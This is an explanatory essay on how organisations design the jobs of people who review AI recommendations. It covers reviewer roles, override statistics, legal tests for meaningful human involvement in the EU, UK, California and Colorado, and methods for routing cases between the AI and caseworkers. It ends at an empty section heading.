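# Designing the jobs of people who review AI output

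## Three jobs called human review

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced, before or soon after an organisation acts on it. Government agencies use AI to assess claims for social benefits, hospitals use it to read scans, and banks and employers use it to sort applicants. Many of them keep people in the process, sometimes by choice and sometimes because they must. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty government policies in the United States require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. They add that policymakers who want a person involved rarely say what that person should do.

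In practice the word "reviewer" covers at least three jobs, which differ mainly in who settles the ordinary case. The ordinary case is a claim with complete papers and nothing in dispute, the sort that fills most of a working day. A discretionary reviewer settles it by weighing the evidence, with the AI output as one input. An exception handler receives only the cases that remain after the AI has settled the ordinary ones. A validator checks the result after the AI has in effect settled the case. In all three jobs the AI output may be a recommendation, meaning that it proposes a decision on a case. It may propose approval or refusal, flag the case for fraud, or give a score with a cut-off. A reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

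### One claim under each job

In an invented example, a part-time warehouse worker applies to a benefits office for housing support. The income on her form is lower than in her employer's payroll record because the payroll figure includes a month of overtime that she will not earn again. The office's AI compares the two figures, finds that the higher one puts her over the income limit, and recommends refusal.

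If the office employs discretionary reviewers, a caseworker decides this claim, and would have decided it even if the figures had agreed. He reads the form and the payslips, may phone the claimant, and judges for himself whether one month's overtime should count. The recommendation is one of several items in the file.

In an office with exception handlers, the AI settles the claims where the figures agree, and no person sees them. This claim reaches a person only because its figures don't match. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses nearly the same example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends that a welfare-eligibility system recognise claims in which income records conflict with the declared income, alert an operator and, where necessary, transfer control. It also warns against assuming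 that the transfer will happen, because a system can register high uncertainty and carry on unless its designers have built in a way for it to stop. Exception handlers therefore can't correct mistakes in the claims they never receive, however well they handle the others.

Validation comes in two forms. In sign-off review, a validator approves each recommendation before it takes effect, so the refusal letter goes out only after she approves it. In sampled review, the AI issues the refusal at once, and a validator later checks a sample of the month's decisions, which probably won't include the warehouse worker's claim.

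Sign-off review and discretionary review look alike from outside because a person's name is on every decision in both. The EDPS points out that if the person accepts the output mainly because the system produced it, a habit known as automation bias, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. It uses a borrowed term, "quasi-automation", for this. Job titles and organisation charts do not show which kind of review an office uses, and legal definitions of human involvement often depend on the difference.

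### Where the distinction comes from

Engineers faced this problem decades before benefits offices did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator and a computer might share control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators at different degrees of automation. It is the usual source for the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale that starts with a person doing everything and ends with a computer acting alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Under this framework, an office can automate the collection of payroll records almost completely and still leave the decision on the claim to a caseworker. The paper also observed that automation changes people's work as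 well as taking some of it away. The change is not always for the better, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The important step on the scale for review work is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Aviation researchers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. (An exception handler, by contrast, receives cases on which the machine has stopped.) *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often giving control as their reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time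 pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. A benefits office with a backlog of small, routine claims meets all of those conditions, so managers there might also want to move from sign-off towards sampled review, though a survey of pilots is weak evidence about caseworkers.

In 2002 the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis made a similar division among government agencies. In street-level agencies, officials who meet the public decide cases. In screen-level agencies, officials decide with and through a computer. In system-level agencies, the computer decides routine cases, and discretion moves to the people who design the system. A validator in a system-level agency is often checking choices that a designer made long before the claim arrived.

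In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 in the levels of automation is a change in kind, though it appears on the scale as one more increment. Up to level 5, there is no decision unless a person acts, and they call that person a gate. From level 6, the process produces decisions by default, and the person can prevent or change a decision but is not needed to make one. They call that person a switch. The practical test is what happens if the reviewer goes home. Under discretionary and sign-off review the claim waits, while under sampled review the refusal stands. For exception handling, the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, because the claims the AI has passed on wait for a person and the rest are decided without one.

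The test cannot replace the question about the ordinary case because it puts sign-off reviewers and discretionary reviewers on the same side. Baum and Laux say that a mandatory approval is a gate "however routine" it becomes, and that a person who approves everything without real judgment oversees nothing. They think a well-prepared person outside the process may protect people better than a perfunctory one inside it. They also allow that one person can hold both positions. An officer might decide passed-on claims in the morning and sign off refusals in the afternoon, and would need different instructions for each task.

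The timing of the review also matters. If the office holds refusals until someone has checked the batch, the checker can still stop a wrong one. If the letters have already gone out, her review follows what Baum and Laux call the asynchronous pattern, in which a correction mainly improves later decisions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied a real case of this pattern for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and its 159 student users, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students already had their answers, and the lecturer used the collected feedback only once to update the assistant. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. A benefits office can do somewhat better, since a validator who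 finds a wrong refusal can reopen the claim and pay arrears, but the claimant will have gone without the money in the meantime.

Large organisations often need more than one of these jobs at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who monitors single outputs, a specialist who reviews borderline cases and developers who study the system's behaviour over time. It also ranks the ways people can reduce harm by how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This is roughly the exception handler's task. Error detection, the validator's task, is more demanding. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An office that pays for discretionary reviewers presumably hopes for synergy, but it should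 not assume it will get it.

### What the reviewer is for

An office also has to know why it wants a person there. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons. A person may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or carry responsibility. An organisation may also keep a person to show that it has done something about the risks, to slow the process down, to preserve a job, or to link the system with its users. One reviewer can serve several of these purposes, but they require different powers.

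Correcting errors requires the authority to change the result. For a time, nobody had that role in MiDAS, a system run by Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. The system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread and, when no reply came, began to take money from wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. The gap between those figures doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' contribution, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Still, a review step that leaves 44% of accusations wrong is a poor one. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but that agreement leaves open what the person's job is.

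A person who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached its result but, according to Crootof and colleagues, does not need the power to change it. Unless the warehouse worker knows that her claim was refused because of the overtime, she cannot judge whether to contest the decision. A sign-off reviewer who sees only a score can offer her no more than a rationalisation. Under sampled review, most claimants could not get even that from the reviewers, who have not looked at their claims.

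The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a decision about someone's life is more humane simply because a person took part in it. In the weak form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person makes it more humane by hearing the claimant's circumstances or giving the claimant a way to respond. Job design barely matters under the strong form, because any human participation is enough. If the weak form is right, a validator who never speaks to a claimant adds very little dignity to the process, however many errors she catches.

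The jobs differ most over responsibility. A reviewer with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it. An organisation that only wants someone to blame can use a reviewer who has none of these. Professions may also defend a job as error correction when the real aim is to keep the job. Crootof and colleagues do not dismiss that aim, but they want people to state it openly, because disguising it rules out other remedies, such as a better algorithm that might remove more errors than the reviewer does.

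### The benefits office in numbers

The invented office receives 10,000 claims a month, and its AI makes a recommendation on each. The error rate, e, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. Here e is 3%, so 300 recommendations a month are wrong and 9,700 are right. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, which is 50% in this office. The false-override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that reviewers change, which is 1%. None of these figures describes a real agency.

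Suppose that reviewers look at every claim. They correct 150 of the 300 wrong recommendations and miss the other 150. They also spoil 1% of the 9,700 correct ones, which is 97 claims. The office ends the month with 247 wrong decisions, only 53 fewer than if it had followed the AI throughout. In general the share of wrong decisions after a full review is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

and the review reduces errors only when eh is greater than (1 − e)f. With e at 3% and h at 50%, the gain disappears once f passes about 1.5%. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one, so a small tendency to meddle can cancel a respectable record of catching mistakes.

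The arithmetic assumes that every claim has a right answer. That is reasonable when checking whether an income was copied correctly, but much less reasonable when judging hardship, where two careful caseworkers may disagree without either being wrong. The three quantities therefore fit validators better than discretionary reviewers.

The office can pay for 500 hours of review a month, or 30,000 minutes. That allows 3 minutes on each of the 10,000 claims or 25 minutes on each of 1,200. Three minutes may be enough to compare two income figures but hardly enough to telephone an employer, so there is no reason to expect h and f to be the same under both arrangements. If the office picks the 1,200 claims at random, they will contain about 36 wrong recommendations. A reviewer who corrected all 36 and introduced no new errors would still remove fewer errors than the 53 that the 3-minute check of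 every claim removes. Even with that faultless reviewer, the 25-minute review removes more errors only if the office can find 1,200 claims that contain more than 53 wrong recommendations.

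## How to tell whether a reviewer really decides

Whether a reviewer really decides depends on their working conditions, most of which an outsider can check. An office may describe its caseworkers as the people who decide even if it gives them three minutes a claim. A practical test is whether the reviewer has authority to change the outcome, time to examine the case, information beyond the AI output, competence to judge that information, and freedom from penalty for disagreeing. The first four roughly match what Crootof and colleagues require before they hold a reviewer responsible. The fifth is needed because a reviewer with the other four may still find that agreeing is the only safe course.

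The simplest way to check a reviewer's authority is to see what happens after an override. Suppose the caseworker grants the warehouse worker's claim against the AI's recommendation. If the payment goes out, the caseworker has authority. If he can only add a note to the file, or if a supervisor must countersign overrides but not agreements, he has less authority than his job title suggests.

To check whether reviewers have enough time, the office can ask an experienced caseworker to decide twenty claims properly without the recommendation, then compare the average time per claim with what the staffing plan allows. To check whether they have enough information, the office can look at what appears on their screen. Payslips and the employer's telephone number help a reviewer decide. A summary of the payslips written by the same AI helps much less, because an error in the recommendation may well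 be in the summary too.

To be competent, the caseworker needs to know the rules on irregular income, what the AI's output means, and where it tends to go wrong. Competence is the least clear-cut part of the test, because a person who doesn't understand the income rules can still decide a claim, though badly. But in practice he will probably rely on the AI's recommendation.

Penalties for disagreeing with the AI are easy to miss because few offices impose them openly. Suppose that accepting the AI's refusal of a claim takes one click, but rejecting it means filling in a six-minute form. If a claim normally takes three minutes, each override takes the time of two other claims, and a manager who counts closed claims will think the careful caseworker is slow.

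Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable epistemic access to the situation (roughly, the ability to know what matters about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to authority, and epistemic access covers information and much of competence. An office can't directly inspect a reviewer's self-control or intentions, but it can inspect workload and penalties, which affect both. A validator on her 150th claim of the day has less self-control than she had in the morning, and one who expects trouble over every override may come to aim mainly at avoiding it.

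The five-part test is therefore easier to apply, but unlike the four conditions, it doesn't cover whether the reviewer cares about the result. A caseworker who doesn't care still passes if he has authority, time, good information, training and a tolerant manager.

A validator may fail the test and still do her own job well. An office creates a problem when it presents someone to claimants, courts or regulators as the person who decides, but gives that person a validator's working conditions.

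### Discretion on paper

ProPublica's article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how the American health insurer had doctors sign its refusals to pay for certain tests and procedures. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for it, and doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

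At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, so the doctors can have read only a small share of them carefully. If a proper reading took only five minutes, they could have read at most 1,200 claims in that time, or 0.4% of the total, even if they spent no time on the rest. Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the software was a simple matching tool, not AI, and that no patient went without care because of the reviews, since they came after treatment. Neither reply addresses whether the doctors decided anything. They had the authority and presumably the medical knowledge to decide, but according to ProPublica's account they didn't have the time or the file.

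Polish job centres are a less extreme case. From 2014 they sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A computer calculated the profile from the person's details and interview answers, and staff could change it. Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that staff had changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. He attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. If he is right, the staff had legal authority but failed the test on time and on penalties. The government abolished the profiling in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against its legal basis.

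The 1 in 100 rate of changes is weaker evidence than the 1.2 seconds, because staff would also make few changes if the computer usually assigned a sensible profile. Staff also entered the interview answers themselves, so a counsellor who wanted a different profile could in principle have recorded an answer differently, which would not count as an override.

### What overrides and timings can prove

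The benefits office can work out how many overrides to expect. Reviewers override when they correct a wrong recommendation and when they spoil a right one, so the expected override rate is

eh + (1 − e)f

With the office's figures (e = 3%, h = 50%, f = 1%), this comes to 1.5% plus 0.97%, or 2.47%. That is 247 overrides a month, the 150 corrections and the 97 spoiled claims together. (The office also ends the month with 247 wrong decisions, but only because a catch rate of exactly 50% makes the errors caught equal to the errors missed.)

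Now suppose a reviewer overrides 247 claims at random without reading them. The AI will have been wrong on about 3% of those, or 7 claims. He will have changed the other 240 from right to wrong. His override rate is the same as his colleagues', but the office would have done far better without him. As the table shows, a very good reviewer could also have that rate.

| Reviewer of 10,000 claims | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
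|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 247 | 7 | 240 | 533 |
| The office's reviewers | 247 | 150 | 97 | 247 |
| Highly accurate | 247 | 240 | 7 | 67 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

We cannot tell these reviewers apart by their override rate, because it is a single number that depends on three unknowns. Setting a target for overrides would do more harm than good, because the easiest way to meet it is to override at random.

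The override rate does limit the share of errors reviewers could have caught, though. Each override corrects at most one error, so that share can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If reviewers at the benefits office made only 50 overrides in a month, they caught at most 50 of the 300 errors, or about 17%. In Poland, if the computer had misplaced 3% of the unemployed, staff who changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles must have left at least two-thirds of the mistakes uncorrected. Calculating the actual limit there would require knowing how often the computer was wrong.

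Figures for one reviewer are noisier still. Someone who handles 500 randomly assigned claims should make about 12 overrides, but chance alone will often produce anything from 6 to 19. A manager who questions the person with 6 about rubber-stamping, or the person with 19 about meddling, may be reacting to chance.

Behavioural data such as override rates and review times can show that a reviewer didn't decide a case, but not that she did. If she approves a twelve-page file in two seconds, she didn't read it. If the file was open for ten minutes, she may have read it or she may have been doing something else. To learn more, an office needs independent answers for some cases. It can add seeded cases, which are test claims with known answers, to the queue unannounced. It can also arrange blind re-review, in which a second person decides a claim without seeing the first decision or the recommendation.

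A seeded case can also test independence directly. The office gives comparable reviewers the same facts, with a recommendation to approve for half of them and a recommendation to refuse for the other half. The difference between the two groups' approval rates measures how much the recommendation moved them. A difference near zero means the reviewers relied on the facts. If nearly all of them follow the recommendation they were given, they are validators at best.

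### Legal tests in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Laws on automated decisions also have to set how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, under which one click by an employee would take a decision outside the article. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

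The Court of Justice of the EU extended the article in another direction in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A bank had refused a loan to the woman who brought the case. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the applicant would otherwise lack protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it to her.

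The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score leads to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. Like any agreement rate, this does not show whether the lenders really decided. Lenders who followed the score blindly would produce the same rate as lenders who studied each application and found the score usually right. Under SCHUFA, though, the form of the bank's procedure matters less for Article 22. A loan officer's name on the refusal does not settle whether the article applies if the score almost entirely determined the outcome.

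The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

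The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Unless a decision involves sensitive data such as health records, the new articles mostly allow it to be solely automated but require safeguards. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. If the invented benefits office were in Britain and its caseworkers only clicked through refusals, refusing the warehouse worker would not automatically be unlawful, but the office would owe her those safeguards.

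The fullest account of real review is in *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wrote for the law that these articles replaced. The ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of additional factors. Reviewers should also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. These expectations cover authority, information and competence in the five-part test. They cover time and penalties only by implication, since reviewers need more than two seconds to weigh a file.

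### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027. *Reminder* (Taft, 2026) explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business meets all of these requirements, its technology does not "substantially replace" human decision-making and the rules don't apply to it. Businesses therefore have a strong reason to give reviewers real discretion, but almost as strong a reason to claim they have done so even if they haven't.

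The rules bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as an annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply to decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not public benefits. A business that uses a covered process must let people either opt out or appeal to a human, with some exceptions.

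California's legislators have also tried to regulate dismissals separately. Senate Bill 7 of 2025 would have required a human reviewer to gather and examine other information whenever an employer relied mainly on an automated output to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and legislators took up the subject again in 2026 with Senate Bill 947.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, passed in May 2026, instead applies when an output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. BCLP (2026), in *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, notes that the act has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. This matters particularly for discretionary reviewers. A hiring manager may really decide, and so satisfy the California test, but could still fall under the Colorado act if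 the score influenced her decision.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer or other user reviews it before or during the decision, Rule 6.2 creates a presumption that the output had material influence. It is then up to the user to rebut the presumption with evidence.

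Rule 6.3 gives a hiring example. A manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no such evidence. The act may apply even if she never sees the individual scores. According to *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026), an output may also have material influence if the employer uses it to filter or narrow what the decision-maker sees.

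The evidence that counts in rebuttal is close to the five-part test. It includes the decision-maker's independent review of "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the act's abbreviation for the technology), the time reasonably necessary for that review, the authority to carry it out, and expertise in the subject. Staney mentions nothing about penalties, but he does list evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output. Such a decision is some sign that disagreement is possible there, but a weak one on its own, because the random reviewer at the benefits office could make 247 of them a month.

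| Part of the test | EU guidelines | California | Colorado, as evidence in rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To make or change the decision | To conduct one's own review |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Reasonably necessary for the review |
| Information | All relevant data | The output and any other relevant information | Substantial information other than the output |
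| Competence | To change the decision | To interpret and use the output | Subject-matter expertise |
| No penalty | Not specified | Not specified | Only indirectly, through past disagreement |

Many employers would struggle to produce this evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for twenty years, writes that records always showed how fast recruiters worked but never how they reasoned. He cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers by the firm JobAssist, in which 59% of those who used several AI systems called managing them a meaningful part of their job. Only 24% said that this work appeared in their job description or performance goals. The survey covers AI users in general, so it is only suggestive about reviewers. Still, an employer that has never written down what a review involves will find it hard to prove later that one took place.

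The presumption settles only whether the act covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. If the act applies, the employer must give rejected candidates an explanation and, on request, a human review.

The act probably would not apply to the invented benefits office, at least if a public body ran it. The act covers public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law took the view in a cover letter that the act does not apply to state and local governments. The department encouraged them to comply voluntarily. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so it might not apply to a private organisation that used AI only to flag claims for fraud.

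At the start of December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still has to give a formal opinion on the rules, the rules and the opinion then go to the Secretary of State, and the rules become final twenty days after publication. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI holds up enforcement. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) covered the court order of April 2026, which dealt with the 2024 law that the act replaced and anticipated a replacement. The attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, and may not make it at all.

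### Objections to Colorado's approach

Business groups objected to the breadth of the act before the attorney general had drafted any rules. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that a "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's standard of substantially replacing human decision-making, and that companies working in several states would face conflicting rules. CTA, which represents the consumer electronics industry, wanted independent human judgment to break the chain of influence from the AI output, so that a decision a person really made would fall outside the act.

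CTA's position fits the ordinary sense of "deciding", and the adopted rules partly accommodate it by letting employers rebut the presumption. The remaining disagreement is mostly about proof. An employer whose managers do read every work sample must now keep evidence of it, which costs money and protects no one in that case. Without the presumption, however, the state would have to prove that a manager relied on a score, and the employer holds the records that might show it. The state has the stronger case here, because override counts can't show whether a manager who agreed with a score judged for herself.

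The US Chamber of Commerce returned to the presumption in October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the department to narrow it to the standard in the act. He also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, staged dates. The department had offered to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement isn't binding and that the department had not defined the phrase. He also complained that it had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. SIFMA (2026), which speaks for the securities industry, had asked in September for enforcement to start in January 2028, and argued that several provisions of the August draft exceeded the department's powers.

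The adopted rules kept both the presumption and the January 2027 date. The complaint about timing has merit, since an employer can't reconstruct evidence of how managers reviewed candidates last spring. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a business has 60 days to correct a violation.

Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, urged them alongside the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. In April, when the court order put off enforcement of the 2024 law, the Center for Democracy & Technology objected to the delay. In a statement that Colorado Politics quoted, it called the harms of AI in decisions about people's livelihoods "real and documented" and regretted that Colorado had again put off protecting residents from them. The same order now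 applies to the new act, so a job applicant rejected in January 2027 may have rights that nobody can enforce for a time.

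## How cases are divided between the AI and the reviewers

Routing is the rule that determines which claims go to a person and which the AI settles alone. Even a reviewer with authority, time and good information can decide only the claims that reach her. Routing sets an exception handler's whole workload, and it can also determine how closely a validator looks at each claim.

### How a claim reaches a person

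In the benefits office, routing starts with the AI's estimate of the chance that its recommendation is wrong. If the AI recommends refusal because it puts the probability that the warehouse worker is over the income limit at 85%, its estimated chance of error is 15%. The office refers the claim to a person if that figure is above a threshold. For this to work, the estimates have to be roughly right on average, so that about 15 of every 100 recommendations with an estimated 15% chance of error are wrong.

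Fixed rules send some claims to a reviewer regardless of the AI's estimate. The office might refer all claims above a certain amount, from people it has recorded as vulnerable, or in categories where the law requires a person to decide. It should also refer a small random sample of the rest, because otherwise it can't learn how often the AI is wrong when its estimate is low.

The number of reviewers limits how many claims can be reviewed. When too many qualify, the sensible response is to adjust the threshold so that fewer do, and to leave the rule for vulnerable claimants and the random share unchanged. The rule does little to protect those claimants if the office suspends it in busy months, and a random share that shrinks under pressure is no longer a fair sample.

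### Where to set the threshold

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) is the usual starting point. It describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. The system declines when its chance of error is greater than the harm of declining divided by the harm of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is 0.2 times as harmful as an error, so the system answers only when its chance of being right is above 80%. The rule gives the same result at 88% and 96%, so the system doesn't need to distinguish between them.

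Chow's original rule takes no account of what happens to an item after the system declines it. A benefits office has to, because its caseworkers also make mistakes. Let p be the AI's chance of error on a claim, q the caseworker's chance of error on the same claim, r the cost of a review and C the cost of a wrong decision. If the AI decides, the expected cost is pC. If the caseworker decides, it is r + qC. The office should therefore refer the claim when pC is greater than qC + r, or, after dividing by C, when

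p > q + r/C

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in a form that works for any measure of loss.

Suppose that caseworkers get 5% of referred claims wrong, a review costs 20 and a wrong decision costs 400, in any currency. The threshold is then 5% + 20/400, or 10%. If the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong, both routes have an expected cost of 40. The AI has a 15% chance of getting the warehouse worker's claim wrong, so the expected cost is 60 if the AI decides it and 40 if a caseworker does. The office should therefore refer it.

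A single threshold is a simplification, because some errors are more harmful than others. Wrongly refusing someone's rent money may do far more harm than overpaying a small sum. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore weights errors separately for each case. The table shows how far the threshold moves when one figure changes.

| Type of claim | q | r | C | Refer when p exceeds |
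|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 5% | 20 | 400 | 10% |
| A wrong decision could cost someone their home | 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 6% |
| Small sum, easy to correct later | 5% | 20 | 100 | 25% |
| Ordinary claim, tired reviewer | 8% | 20 | 400 | 13% |

The rule can also give results that an office may not like. For example, the AI might be wrong about 30% of claims from people who are paid in cash and have no records, and caseworkers about 28%. The AI's error rate is then below the threshold of 33%, so the rule leaves these claims to the AI, even though they are among the hardest, because a person would hardly do better. If the AI were more accurate than the caseworkers on every claim, the rule would refer nothing. The rule is based only on errors and money, so an office that wants a person to hear the claimant or give reasons needs a fixed rule to ensure that.

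### The office's 1,200 referrals

The office can review 1,200 claims a month for 25 minutes each. If it picked them at random, they would include about 36 of the month's 300 wrong recommendations. Suppose that using the AI's estimates to pick them raises that number to 180. The AI then settles the other 8,800 claims with 120 errors, an error rate of 1.36%. That is less than half the original 3%, although the AI is no more accurate than before.

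If caseworkers get 5% of the referred claims wrong, they add 60 errors, and the office ends the month with 180 wrong decisions, compared with 247 after a three-minute check of every claim and 300 with no review. Both kinds of review take 500 hours, which cost 24,000 at 20 per 25-minute review. The three-minute check saves 21,200 by preventing 53 errors, which is less than it costs. Routing saves 48,000 by preventing 120 errors.

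The advantage depends on how accurately the AI flags its doubtful recommendations. Because routing has to make up for 60 caseworker errors, it beats the three-minute check only if the 1,200 claims contain more than 113 of the AI's errors. An office can't assume its system is this good, so it has to have people decide some claims from both groups and compare the error rates.

Suppose 1,400 claims have an estimate above 10%, but the office can review only 1,200. It raises the threshold until 200 drop out, perhaps to 11%. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best policy under a cap has this form. The policy subtracts a fixed amount, which economists call a shadow price, from the score of whoever is in short supply, and then gives each case to whoever has the higher adjusted score. At the benefits office, one more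 review at the 11% mark would prevent an expected loss of 24 (6% of 400) and cost 20. The shadow price is the difference, 4, which is roughly how much the office loses on each claim that just misses a review. That figure is a better argument for hiring than the length of the queue.

The result in Wu and colleagues also implies that people should first receive the claims on which their advantage over the AI is largest, which may not be the claims the AI is least sure about. For example, a payroll mismatch that a caseworker can clear up with one telephone call should come before a cash-in-hand claim that nobody can clear up, even if the AI is less certain about the cash-in-hand claim.

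### Training the router on people's strengths

A threshold on the AI's own uncertainty, combined with a single average value for q, cannot identify those claims. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) reports that earlier work had shown that such thresholds do not divide cases as well as possible, and had proposed training a separate model to route cases, an approach called learning to defer.

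Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat dividing cases between the AI and a person as a single problem of minimising a total penalty. The training data contain past cases with the right answer, the AI's answer and the person's answer. Each case that the router leaves to the AI adds C to the total if the AI is wrong and nothing otherwise. Each case that it sends to the person adds r, plus C if the person is wrong. Training adjusts the router to minimise the total. At the benefits office, such a router might learn that caseworkers are much better than the AI at irregular overtime but no better at adding up rent.

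Some methods train the AI and the router together. Others train only the router, which suits an office that has bought its AI from a supplier. Soen and colleagues study the second kind and note that simple confidence rules can fail when the reviewers are specialists or when the cases change over time.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who should get a case. Wu and colleagues compared two older language models on multiple-choice questions. One answered 47% correctly and the other 32%, yet the weaker model did better on college chemistry. A caseworker who is less accurate than the AI overall may likewise be the right person for a particular kind of claim.

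The main practical obstacle to training a router is a lack of data. An office usually knows what a caseworker decided only on the claims she received, and it often doesn't know whether those decisions were right. To get the missing data, it would have to pay people to decide claims that the AI could have settled. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumed this data was available with no limit on spending, and proposes a way to choose which expert judgments to pay for.

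People's accuracy also changes during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods treat it as constant. Their method tracks how much work a person has already done and uses fatigue curves from psychology to predict how that affects accuracy. They report better results than existing methods on several datasets. A benefits office could get some of the same improvement more cheaply by limiting the number of referrals each caseworker receives in a day.

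### Errors that the AI is sure about

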